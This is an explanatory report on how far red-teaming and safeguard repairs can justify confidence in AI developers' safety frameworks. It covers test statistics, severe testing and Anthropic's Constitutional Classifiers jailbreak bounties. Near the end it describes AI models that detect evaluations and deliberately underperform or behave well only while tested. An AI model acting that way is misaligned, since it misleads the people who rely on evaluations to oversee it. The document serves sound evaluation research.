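# How AI developers can justify confidence in a safety framework after adversarial testing

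## Safety frameworks, red-teaming and the claims that need support

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tracks, how it tests its models for them, what safeguards it requires and who makes the decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. They also attack their own safeguards to test them, which is called red-teaming. When an attack succeeds, they repair the safeguard and sometimes rewrite the policy. These changes presumably improve the framework, but they aren't enough to justify relying on it, because a company can fix every flaw its testers find and still track the wrong risks, set its limits too high or miss its own deadlines.

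Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, companies pledged to publish frameworks, and twelve had done so by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared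 them. Laws now cover these frameworks too. Developers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. New York and Illinois have similar laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

### What a framework contains

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. It also covers models that speed up AI research and misaligned models, which act against the intentions of the people in charge of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated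 research. It has none for cyberattacks, which the company assesses separately.

Within each category, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer then uses tests to estimate how close a model is to that threshold. Google DeepMind also defines an "alert threshold", meant to give warning if a model might cross the capability threshold before the next full assessment.

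Safeguards come in two broad kinds. Some limit what people can do with the model in use, such as training it to refuse requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers) and restricting access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can remove the other safeguards. The remaining danger is the residual risk, and someone has to either accept it or withhold the model.

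The frameworks vary a good deal in whom they make responsible. Anthropic names its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, calls the new governance section thin. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that all twelve companies' policies address accountability in some way and eight state conditions for halting development.

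### One threshold, from test to release

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The upper one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The harm at issue is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

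That describes a situation no test reproduces. Anthropic approximates it with automated tasks and with exercises in which experts work alongside the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for the model of November 2026. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5 model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

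Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Two months earlier, it had reached the same conclusion about the previous version, "with some uncertainty", in its *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies a release. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agreed with the November decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed it. The complaint seems fair, because the numbers rose and Anthropic relied on expert judgement to conclude that the model was still below the threshold.

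The verdict determined which safeguards the policy required. Above CB-1, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, along with access controls, continual red-teaming and security for the weights. Above CB-2, it would extend protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses. The company then released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

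In 2026 OpenAI went through the same steps with a model that did cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains the April 2025 version, sets out two levels. A system at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a system at Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for a model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's agentic uses, in which it acts through software tools. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at Critical, and the company released it broadly the same day with stronger protections. Because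 Astra had reached Critical, the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards.

### Red-teaming and the repair cycle

Red-teamers are people or programs that try to make safeguards fail. In misuse testing, they act as malicious users and look for a jailbreak, a way to get the model to answer questions it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for nearly any forbidden question in a domain. Some testers are employees, and others are outsiders responding to a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported weaknesses. In misalignment testing, the adversary may be the model itself, and Google DeepMind wants tests to address whether the particular model being tested could get around its controls.

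A red-team result means little unless the reader knows how severe a failure the testers were looking for. If a tester spends a week extracting one partly useful answer, the classifier has failed, but few people would conclude that the framework has. Anthropic's standard for CB-1 is a strong case that safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", which allows for occasional circumvention. Its September system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out milder ones.

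Safeguards also err when they block harmless requests. Anthropic accepted a fair amount of this in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to get a wider safety margin, though it adjusted them to block fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch. Each such adjustment makes the safeguard slightly different from the one that earlier testers attacked.

Google DeepMind's framework follows the usual cycle, in which staff build safeguards, attack them, study how real adversaries might behave, improve the safeguards and repeat the process. They write up the residual risk. For a model at one of the critical thresholds, they add a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated use. A governance body decides whether to release the model. Afterwards, incidents and monitoring can reopen the assessment.

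In 2024, Anthropic published a plan for responding to jailbreaks found after release (Anthropic, 2026). When a monitoring program or a bug-bounty hunter finds a new jailbreak, engineers patch it, or tighten the model's instructions if the patch will take time. They then retrain the classifiers and retest the repaired safeguard by attacking it with the new pattern. A retest limited to that pattern can show that the jailbreak has been fixed, but not how many similar ones remain.

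Revising the policy takes longer, and a revision can tighten or weaken it. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Before the second, it reviewed its own conduct and found, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the deadline to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval had led to rushed, poorer testing. That may well be right, but the revision still removed a failure by relaxing the rule. Someone who hears only that a company "updated its framework after finding problems" cannot tell whether the rules became stricter or looser. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions across the industry that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

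### Four claims

A developer that reports having red-teamed its models and revised its framework could be asserting any of these:

1. Resistance: a safeguard resists a given attack.
2. Residual risk: the risk that remains is below the limit the framework states.
3. Adherence: the company follows its framework.
4. Adequacy: the framework is itself good enough, in the risks it covers, the places where it draws its lines and what it demands there.

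Red-teaming measures resistance directly, for the attackers, the hours and the version of the model involved.

Estimating residual risk from there takes much more information. Google DeepMind's list of relevant factors includes how many people will have access, how often anyone attempts this kind of misuse, what would follow if a safeguard failed, and what other public models offer. If a competitor's model is equally capable and less well guarded, the harm that Google DeepMind's own release adds counts as smaller, so the assessed risk can fall even if the safeguard has not changed. The limit itself is a more basic problem. Every company that Stelling and colleagues examined scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable", which make it hard to check whether a risk is below the limit.

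Reviewers can largely check adherence to a safety framework from records of when the tests took place, who signed, and whether the promised report appeared. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its adherence, which "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could therefore pass such a review with a dangerous model on the market, or fail one over a lapse that did no harm. Anthropic, for example, judged that its three-day delay posed minimal risk.

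Google DeepMind periodically reviews its framework, separately assessing whether staff followed it (adherence) and whether it is appropriate for the risks (adequacy). Stelling and colleagues examined adequacy from outside the companies, scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would have scored 51%. The scores measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, not the commitment's quality or whether the company keeps it. A low score is therefore decent evidence of a gap in the framework, but a high score would have been much weaker evidence that the framework was adequate.

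Red-teaming can show that a framework's safeguards resist attack without showing that the framework is adequate. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, though the company labels it exploratory. If a red team spent months on OpenAI's biological safeguards and never got through, that would be good evidence that those safeguards resist attack, but it would have no bearing on whether OpenAI was right to drop manipulation from its critical risks. Judging that decision would require knowing how much damage a persuasive model can do and whether another policy already deals with it.

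### Who needs the confidence

The people who decide on release need to know about residual risk and are the best placed to find out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the full risk report, which is the company's assessment of the dangers its models pose, along with colleagues' criticisms of it. Release decision-makers need red-teamers to report bad news early, including partly successful attacks. They also answer for the commercial cost of a delay, so their satisfaction is weak evidence for anyone else.

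Regulators start from the company's promises. Ziosi and colleagues describe the Californian approach as one that trusts developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it. An official enforcing a framework needs dated records to compare with its text. Even good records can't show whether the promises are sufficient, so a legislator asking that question needs other evidence.

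Stelling and colleagues point out that businesses that build a model into their own products may inherit operational and legal risks from it. They will want to know whether the safeguards hold in their setting and how often those safeguards will obstruct legitimate work.

Members of the public would suffer from a catastrophic misuse even if they had never used the product, yet they see the least evidence about its safety. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. Its policy acknowledges that the redactions may be so extensive that an outside reader "could not meaningfully assess" the conclusions, and promises an external review if that happens with a model past the automated-research threshold. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but observed that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting. Outside readers therefore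 need good reasons to believe whoever reports a red-team result before they can rely on it.

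## How much a passed test can show

Suppose readers believe the company's report that testers tried 520 times to get a harmful answer and the model refused every time. The model's failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not turn up in that many attempts. Under a few assumptions, an upper limit on the rate can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The limit after a clean run

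Call the probability that any one attempt succeeds p, and assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The model then survives a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

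(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than a few dozen. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 520, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 attempts.

Passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, is reassuring if the concern is a model that fails once in 50 attempts, but not if it is one that fails once in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 without a failure. Testers would need 2,995 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05). The largest of the eight public test sets reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) had only 2,100 prompts.

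Real tests also tend to break the independence assumption. Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A human expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to inflate the evidence by counting those messages separately.

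Published figures often omit the data readers need to make these corrections. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

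### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

To estimate the probability that a system is safe, rather than just an upper limit on its failure rate, a reader needs a starting estimate and a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the test result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the starting odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours safety.

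A clean test run is weaker evidence of safety when the failures being tested for are rare. Kaur compares an unsafe model that fails once in 1,000 attempts with a safe one that fails half as often. The probability of completing 520 attempts without a failure is 0.59 for the unsafe model and 0.77 for the safe one. After seeing that result, a reader who started at 50% should think there is a 44% chance that the model is unsafe. If the unsafe model instead fails once in 100 attempts and the safe one once in 200, the same result should lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 7%.

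The number of clean trials needed for a given ratio τ is about −ln(τ) / (p(1 − r)), where p is the unsafe model's failure rate and r is the safe model's rate as a fraction of it. Kaur works this out for r = 0.5:

| Effect on the odds that the model is unsafe | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
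| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on the stakes. The bottom row applies to a regulator who starts from even odds that the model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

If developers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that a model is unsafe once the unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for longer benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The boundary is approximate because the 100,000 is an assumption. Automated attackers can send far more prompts than that, though near-copies add little evidence. The choice of r has a small effect, since comparing the unsafe model with a perfect one instead would move the boundary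 only by a factor of two. It is unclear which dangers fall below the boundary. Kaur doesn't claim that weapons misuse does, because nobody has measured those rates well.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that partly makes up for the shortage of trials. Researchers estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test query, instead of only counting the bad answers that appear. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to the much larger number of queries a model will receive after release. This gets more information from each query, but the forecast depends on the extreme cases following the fitted curve and on future queries resembling the test queries. The second assumption will be doubtful when people are actively looking for a weakness.

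### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A skilled red team can produce much better evidence than a fixed list of prompts. How much better depends on how likely the team is to break an unsafe system and how likely it is to break a safe one. The second probability is rarely zero, because "safe" here means that the system's risk is acceptable, and a determined expert may get something past almost any safeguard.

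If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence when the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 attempts. If a second campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, its failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and even five independent failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If both rates were 90%, a failure would provide no evidence about whether the system is safe.

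Companies usually report an attack's success rate, which doesn't distinguish between these campaigns. Chouldechova, Cooper, Barocas and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They examine when the rates support comparisons between systems and conclude that the conditions rarely hold.

Testers can estimate the first probability by attacking a system they know to be unsafe. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) does this for automated attacks on software. Over 400 runs against a target with known flaws, the most reliable AI model achieved full exploitation 85% of the time. A single failed run by that attacker would be weak reassurance, since it fails 15% of the time even when the flaws are there. The second probability is harder to estimate, because testers would need a system they already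 know to be acceptably safe. Where no estimate is possible, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which is the cautious choice.

Suppose a red team finds a serious flaw in 60% of unsafe systems and wrongly reports one in 10% of safe systems. The team is then 0.44 times as likely to find nothing in an unsafe system as in a safe one (0.4/0.9). If it finds nothing, a reader who began at even odds should put the chance that the system is unsafe at 31%. If three teams work independently and all find nothing, the ratio is 0.44 cubed, about 0.09, and the chance drops to 8%. But if the teams use the same method and would all miss the same flaws, their results count as a single trial and the chance stays near 31%. The result also depends on the reader's starting estimate. A sceptic who began 90% sure that the system was unsafe would still put the chance at 44% after three independent teams found nothing.

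Real teams will usually fall between full independence and complete overlap, and having separate staff does not guarantee independence. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably hard and the other versions are more likely to fail too. Red teams plausibly tend to miss the same flaws as each other, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

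Testing teams can also share a blind spot because of how the test is designed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that no attacker, however clever, will find a harm that is missing from the fixed list they work from. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) revealed harms that English benchmarks missed. Hiring another team to work from the same English list would have added very little.

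### What repairs do to the evidence

The arithmetic so far applies to a system that stays the same during testing, but engineers repair the flaws that testers find. A system repaired to block a known attack will pass the old test whether or not other serious flaws remain, so that pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that the system is safe overall.

Repeating a test until the system passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose a flawed system has a 20% chance of passing each round, and a sound one has a 90% chance. If the company allows up to five rounds, the flawed system has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance of passing at least once, and the sound system is almost certain to. If a reader starts with a 50% probability that the system is flawed, a pass in a single-round test gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and lowers that probability to 18%. If the company allowed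 up to five rounds and reports only that the system passed, the ratio is about 0.67 and the probability falls only to 40%.

This assumes that the repairs between rounds achieve nothing, which is too pessimistic for most real repairs, but it is unsafe to assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini note that most statistical models of debugging assume perfect fixes, although a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the system. They see running the repaired system for a long time without a failure as the only way to become confident in a fix. After each repair, developers therefore have to rebuild much of the confidence they gained from earlier testing.

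### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo sets two general requirements for a passed test to count as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been very unlikely to pass so well if it were false. A claim that meets both has passed a severe test. A red team could work hard for months without testing a framework severely, if its methods had little chance of finding the flaw. An earlier statement of the idea, in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), comes close to describing careless retesting. On that account, a pass isn't evidence if someone would have found a way to obtain one even if the claim were false. Mayo calls such cases "Bad Evidence, No Test" in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*.

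Many Bayesian statisticians don't accept that severity matters once the results are in, because they hold that all the evidence in a set of data lies in the likelihoods of the competing hypotheses. On that view, a researcher's reasons for stopping an experiment don't affect what the results show. Mayo replies that a researcher who may continue until a striking result appears is certain to get one eventually, even when there is no real effect. The likelihoods don't reflect this, because they are the same as if the researcher had fixed the sample size in advance.

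The two sides disagree about a red-team report only when the reader has the full record of test rounds. If a company hides its failed rounds, a Bayesian will also discount the pass, because "at least one pass in an unknown number of rounds" has a different likelihood from "one pass in one round". Outside readers seldom have the full record, so they have good reason to ask about the procedure.

Mayo's second objection is that a likelihood ratio can strongly favor one hypothesis over another without showing that the favored one is true. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so by comparison it overwhelmingly supports the hypothesis that 90% are white. But it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, when a tester repeats a known attack on a repaired model, a pass is strong evidence that the old flaw is gone but almost no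 evidence against a different flaw. A company that reports only the result for the old flaw can make a weak test look decisive.

### Making a retest count

Fresh attackers help because people from earlier rounds tend to return to what worked before. Under Kaur's standard, a new trial restarts the procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. The new team shouldn't simply inherit the old team's list of attacks, or it will share the old team's blind spots.

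Held-out attacks are ones the engineers haven't seen when they build the repair. If the repaired model resists the familiar attacks but fails against the held-out ones, the engineers have patched particular cases and left the underlying weakness. Once the engineers have studied a held-out attack, it can no longer show this difference, so someone has to keep producing new ones. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain the attacks and control access to them, which would also make it harder for a company to prepare for them.

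A stopping rule sets the number of rounds and the standard for passing before testing begins. It can allow repeated testing, but each round has to be harder to pass to make up for the extra chances. In the earlier example, a flawed system had a 20% chance of passing one round. To keep its overall chance at 20% across five rounds, the company would need a test that a flawed system passes only about 4% of the time in each round. Without a stopping rule, a company under commercial pressure can stop at the first good result and sincerely believe that the last repair worked.

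The company should then report every round, including those it failed. It should also say who the attackers were and what they had to work with, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results can change significantly with the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. Current disclosures fall far short of this. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how much the trials depended on one another.

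### Estimating the flaws nobody found

When testers do find flaws, the overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, a second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all flaws, the total is 20. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so 4 remain. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6.

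Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Researchers brought it to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. It is useful there because inspections catch only 57% of defects on average, according to a review cited by El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. They used simulations to test whether the overlap between two inspectors' findings could help a manager decide whether to order another inspection. The best estimator they tried, a variant by Chapman that corrects for small samples, did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

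The estimate is very imprecise with numbers this small. Chapman's version gives 19.4 flaws in the example, with a rough 95% interval from the 16 already found to about 25. This means that between zero and about nine flaws could remain, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently, test the same unchanged system, and agree on what counts as the same flaw. The simple formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and it most often goes wrong because they aren't. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software work doesn't fully meet the assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. The error can be large. If the system in the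 example also had 30 flaws that neither team's methods could reach, the teams' lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20.

AI systems fit these assumptions even less well. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared an AI code reviewer with the security company Snyk's own scanner. The reviewer found every flaw on the scanner's list in some categories and none in others. Two copies of that reviewer would agree almost perfectly on those flaws, so they would seem to have missed nothing. The reviewer also reported 161 distinct findings outside the scanner's list, and 80 of them appeared in only one of five identical runs (Snyk, 2026). Many of those 80 could be false alarms, but they would still reduce the overlap between runs and raise the estimate of undiscovered flaws.

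Jailbreaks are also hard to count. Two prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words could count as one flaw or two, and the choice changes the overlap. If engineers fix the first team's discoveries before the second team starts, there will be no overlap and the formula won't work. A bad estimate may also go unnoticed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlap to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. The method worked under some conditions and failed under others, and its output didn't show when it had failed. Overlap is probably safest to use as a sign that flaws remain. Two capable teams with few findings in common have almost certainly missed a lot, but a large overlap does little to show that they found most of the flaws.

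### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers met these problems decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

If testers start with no information about a system's failure rate and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours, testers would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior knowledge would shorten the test, but most of the confidence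 would then come from that knowledge.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

Repairing faults along the way doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs, fitted a curve to the improvement after each repair and extended it to the required reliability. Finding just the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The faults that cause the most failures appear first, so each later repair requires more testing and brings less improvement. In one command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew about twelvefold between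 the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A red team that finds many jailbreaks in its first week and very few in its tenth may be seeing the same pattern. The slowdown is a sign of progress, but many hard-to-find jailbreaks could remain.

A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. If all n products from a development process have been safe, and an observer began with no opinion about the process, the probability that the next product will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, or 86%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones. That assumption is harder to defend for AI models, since each new model is supposed to be more capable than the last.

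AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability can be measured when testing runs much faster than real use, but they add that someone must also decide whether each output is correct. For a language model, that check can be slow, particularly when it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer would really help to make a weapon.

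### Real use and behaviour under test

A test with no failures limits the likely failure rate only for the kind of input the testers used. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. The difference can be extreme when an attacker chooses the inputs. A weakness might appear in only one random prompt in a million, so almost any benchmark would miss it, but someone who has discovered it might trigger it with nearly every prompt.

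Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use. They may represent attacks better, since that is their purpose, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Kaur thinks building one would be more useful than making the existing benchmarks longer.

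The model must also behave the same way in testing as in use. Unlike bridges and autopilots, some AI models can tell when they are probably being evaluated, and researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If testers estimate how often a red team breaks unsafe systems by using a reference model that doesn't hide its abilities, the estimate will be too high for a model that does, and a failed attack will seem more reassuring than it is.

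More testing may not help if a model recognises the test and decides to behave well from then on. Its answers would all follow from that one decision, so a thousand clean results could amount to little more than a single observation. Kaur argues formally that when one policy governs the model's behaviour throughout an evaluation, the results together can carry no more information than that policy reveals.

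## Red-team experiments on safeguards, before and after repair

Anthropic has published an unusually long record of outsiders attacking one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, engineers repairing it, and outsiders attacking it again. Engineers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates examples of each kind to train the classifiers. If a new danger appears, the engineers can amend the list and retrain the classifiers.

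### The first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype safeguard for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight hundred people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, availability and ethics, and about 183 actively took part.

Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one method that would get all ten answered. An automated grader passed an answer if it scored at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report covered, and $95,000 in total.

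The volunteers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). This may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and only nine contained more than six such answers. At full detail, the best report contained five answers, and the best participant got six across several reports.

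One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. Anthropic traced it to an installation error that let some text through after the classifiers had flagged it, and didn't count the report as a jailbreak. That is fair for judging whether the classifiers work, but a safety framework depends on the installed system, which had failed.

The prototype tested in the bounty was also too impractical for Anthropic to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service.

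### The revised version and the public challenge

Engineers expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds for blocking and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They also gave the classifiers a new constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

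Sharma and colleagues tested the revised version with machine-generated attacks, some of which used techniques absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, and no single technique worked on all ten test questions.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. From 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours on it, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper. No one got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come very close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

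It is unclear whether the attackers needed all five days or only started trying hard once there was prize money. Anthropic offered none until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The breaks came about three days later.

The challenge also shows that the prototype's clean record in the first bounty is weak evidence that it was any stronger than the version that was jailbroken within a week. If volunteers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a campaign of 4,720 hours has a 28% chance of finding none. The prototype probably was stronger, but mainly because it refused so many requests.

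Similarly, many published defences held against a fixed set of attacks and then failed against attackers who adapted to them, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes three further designs from Anthropic. The first used a single classifier to read each answer together with its question, instead of screening them separately. This took more compute, so the second design screened exchanges with a lightweight classifier and passed only suspicious ones to a classifier that needed more compute. In the third, the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity that takes almost no extra compute.

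Volunteers attacked all three designs and the older one, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a break as serious if it got more than five questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks on all eight questions | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
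| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

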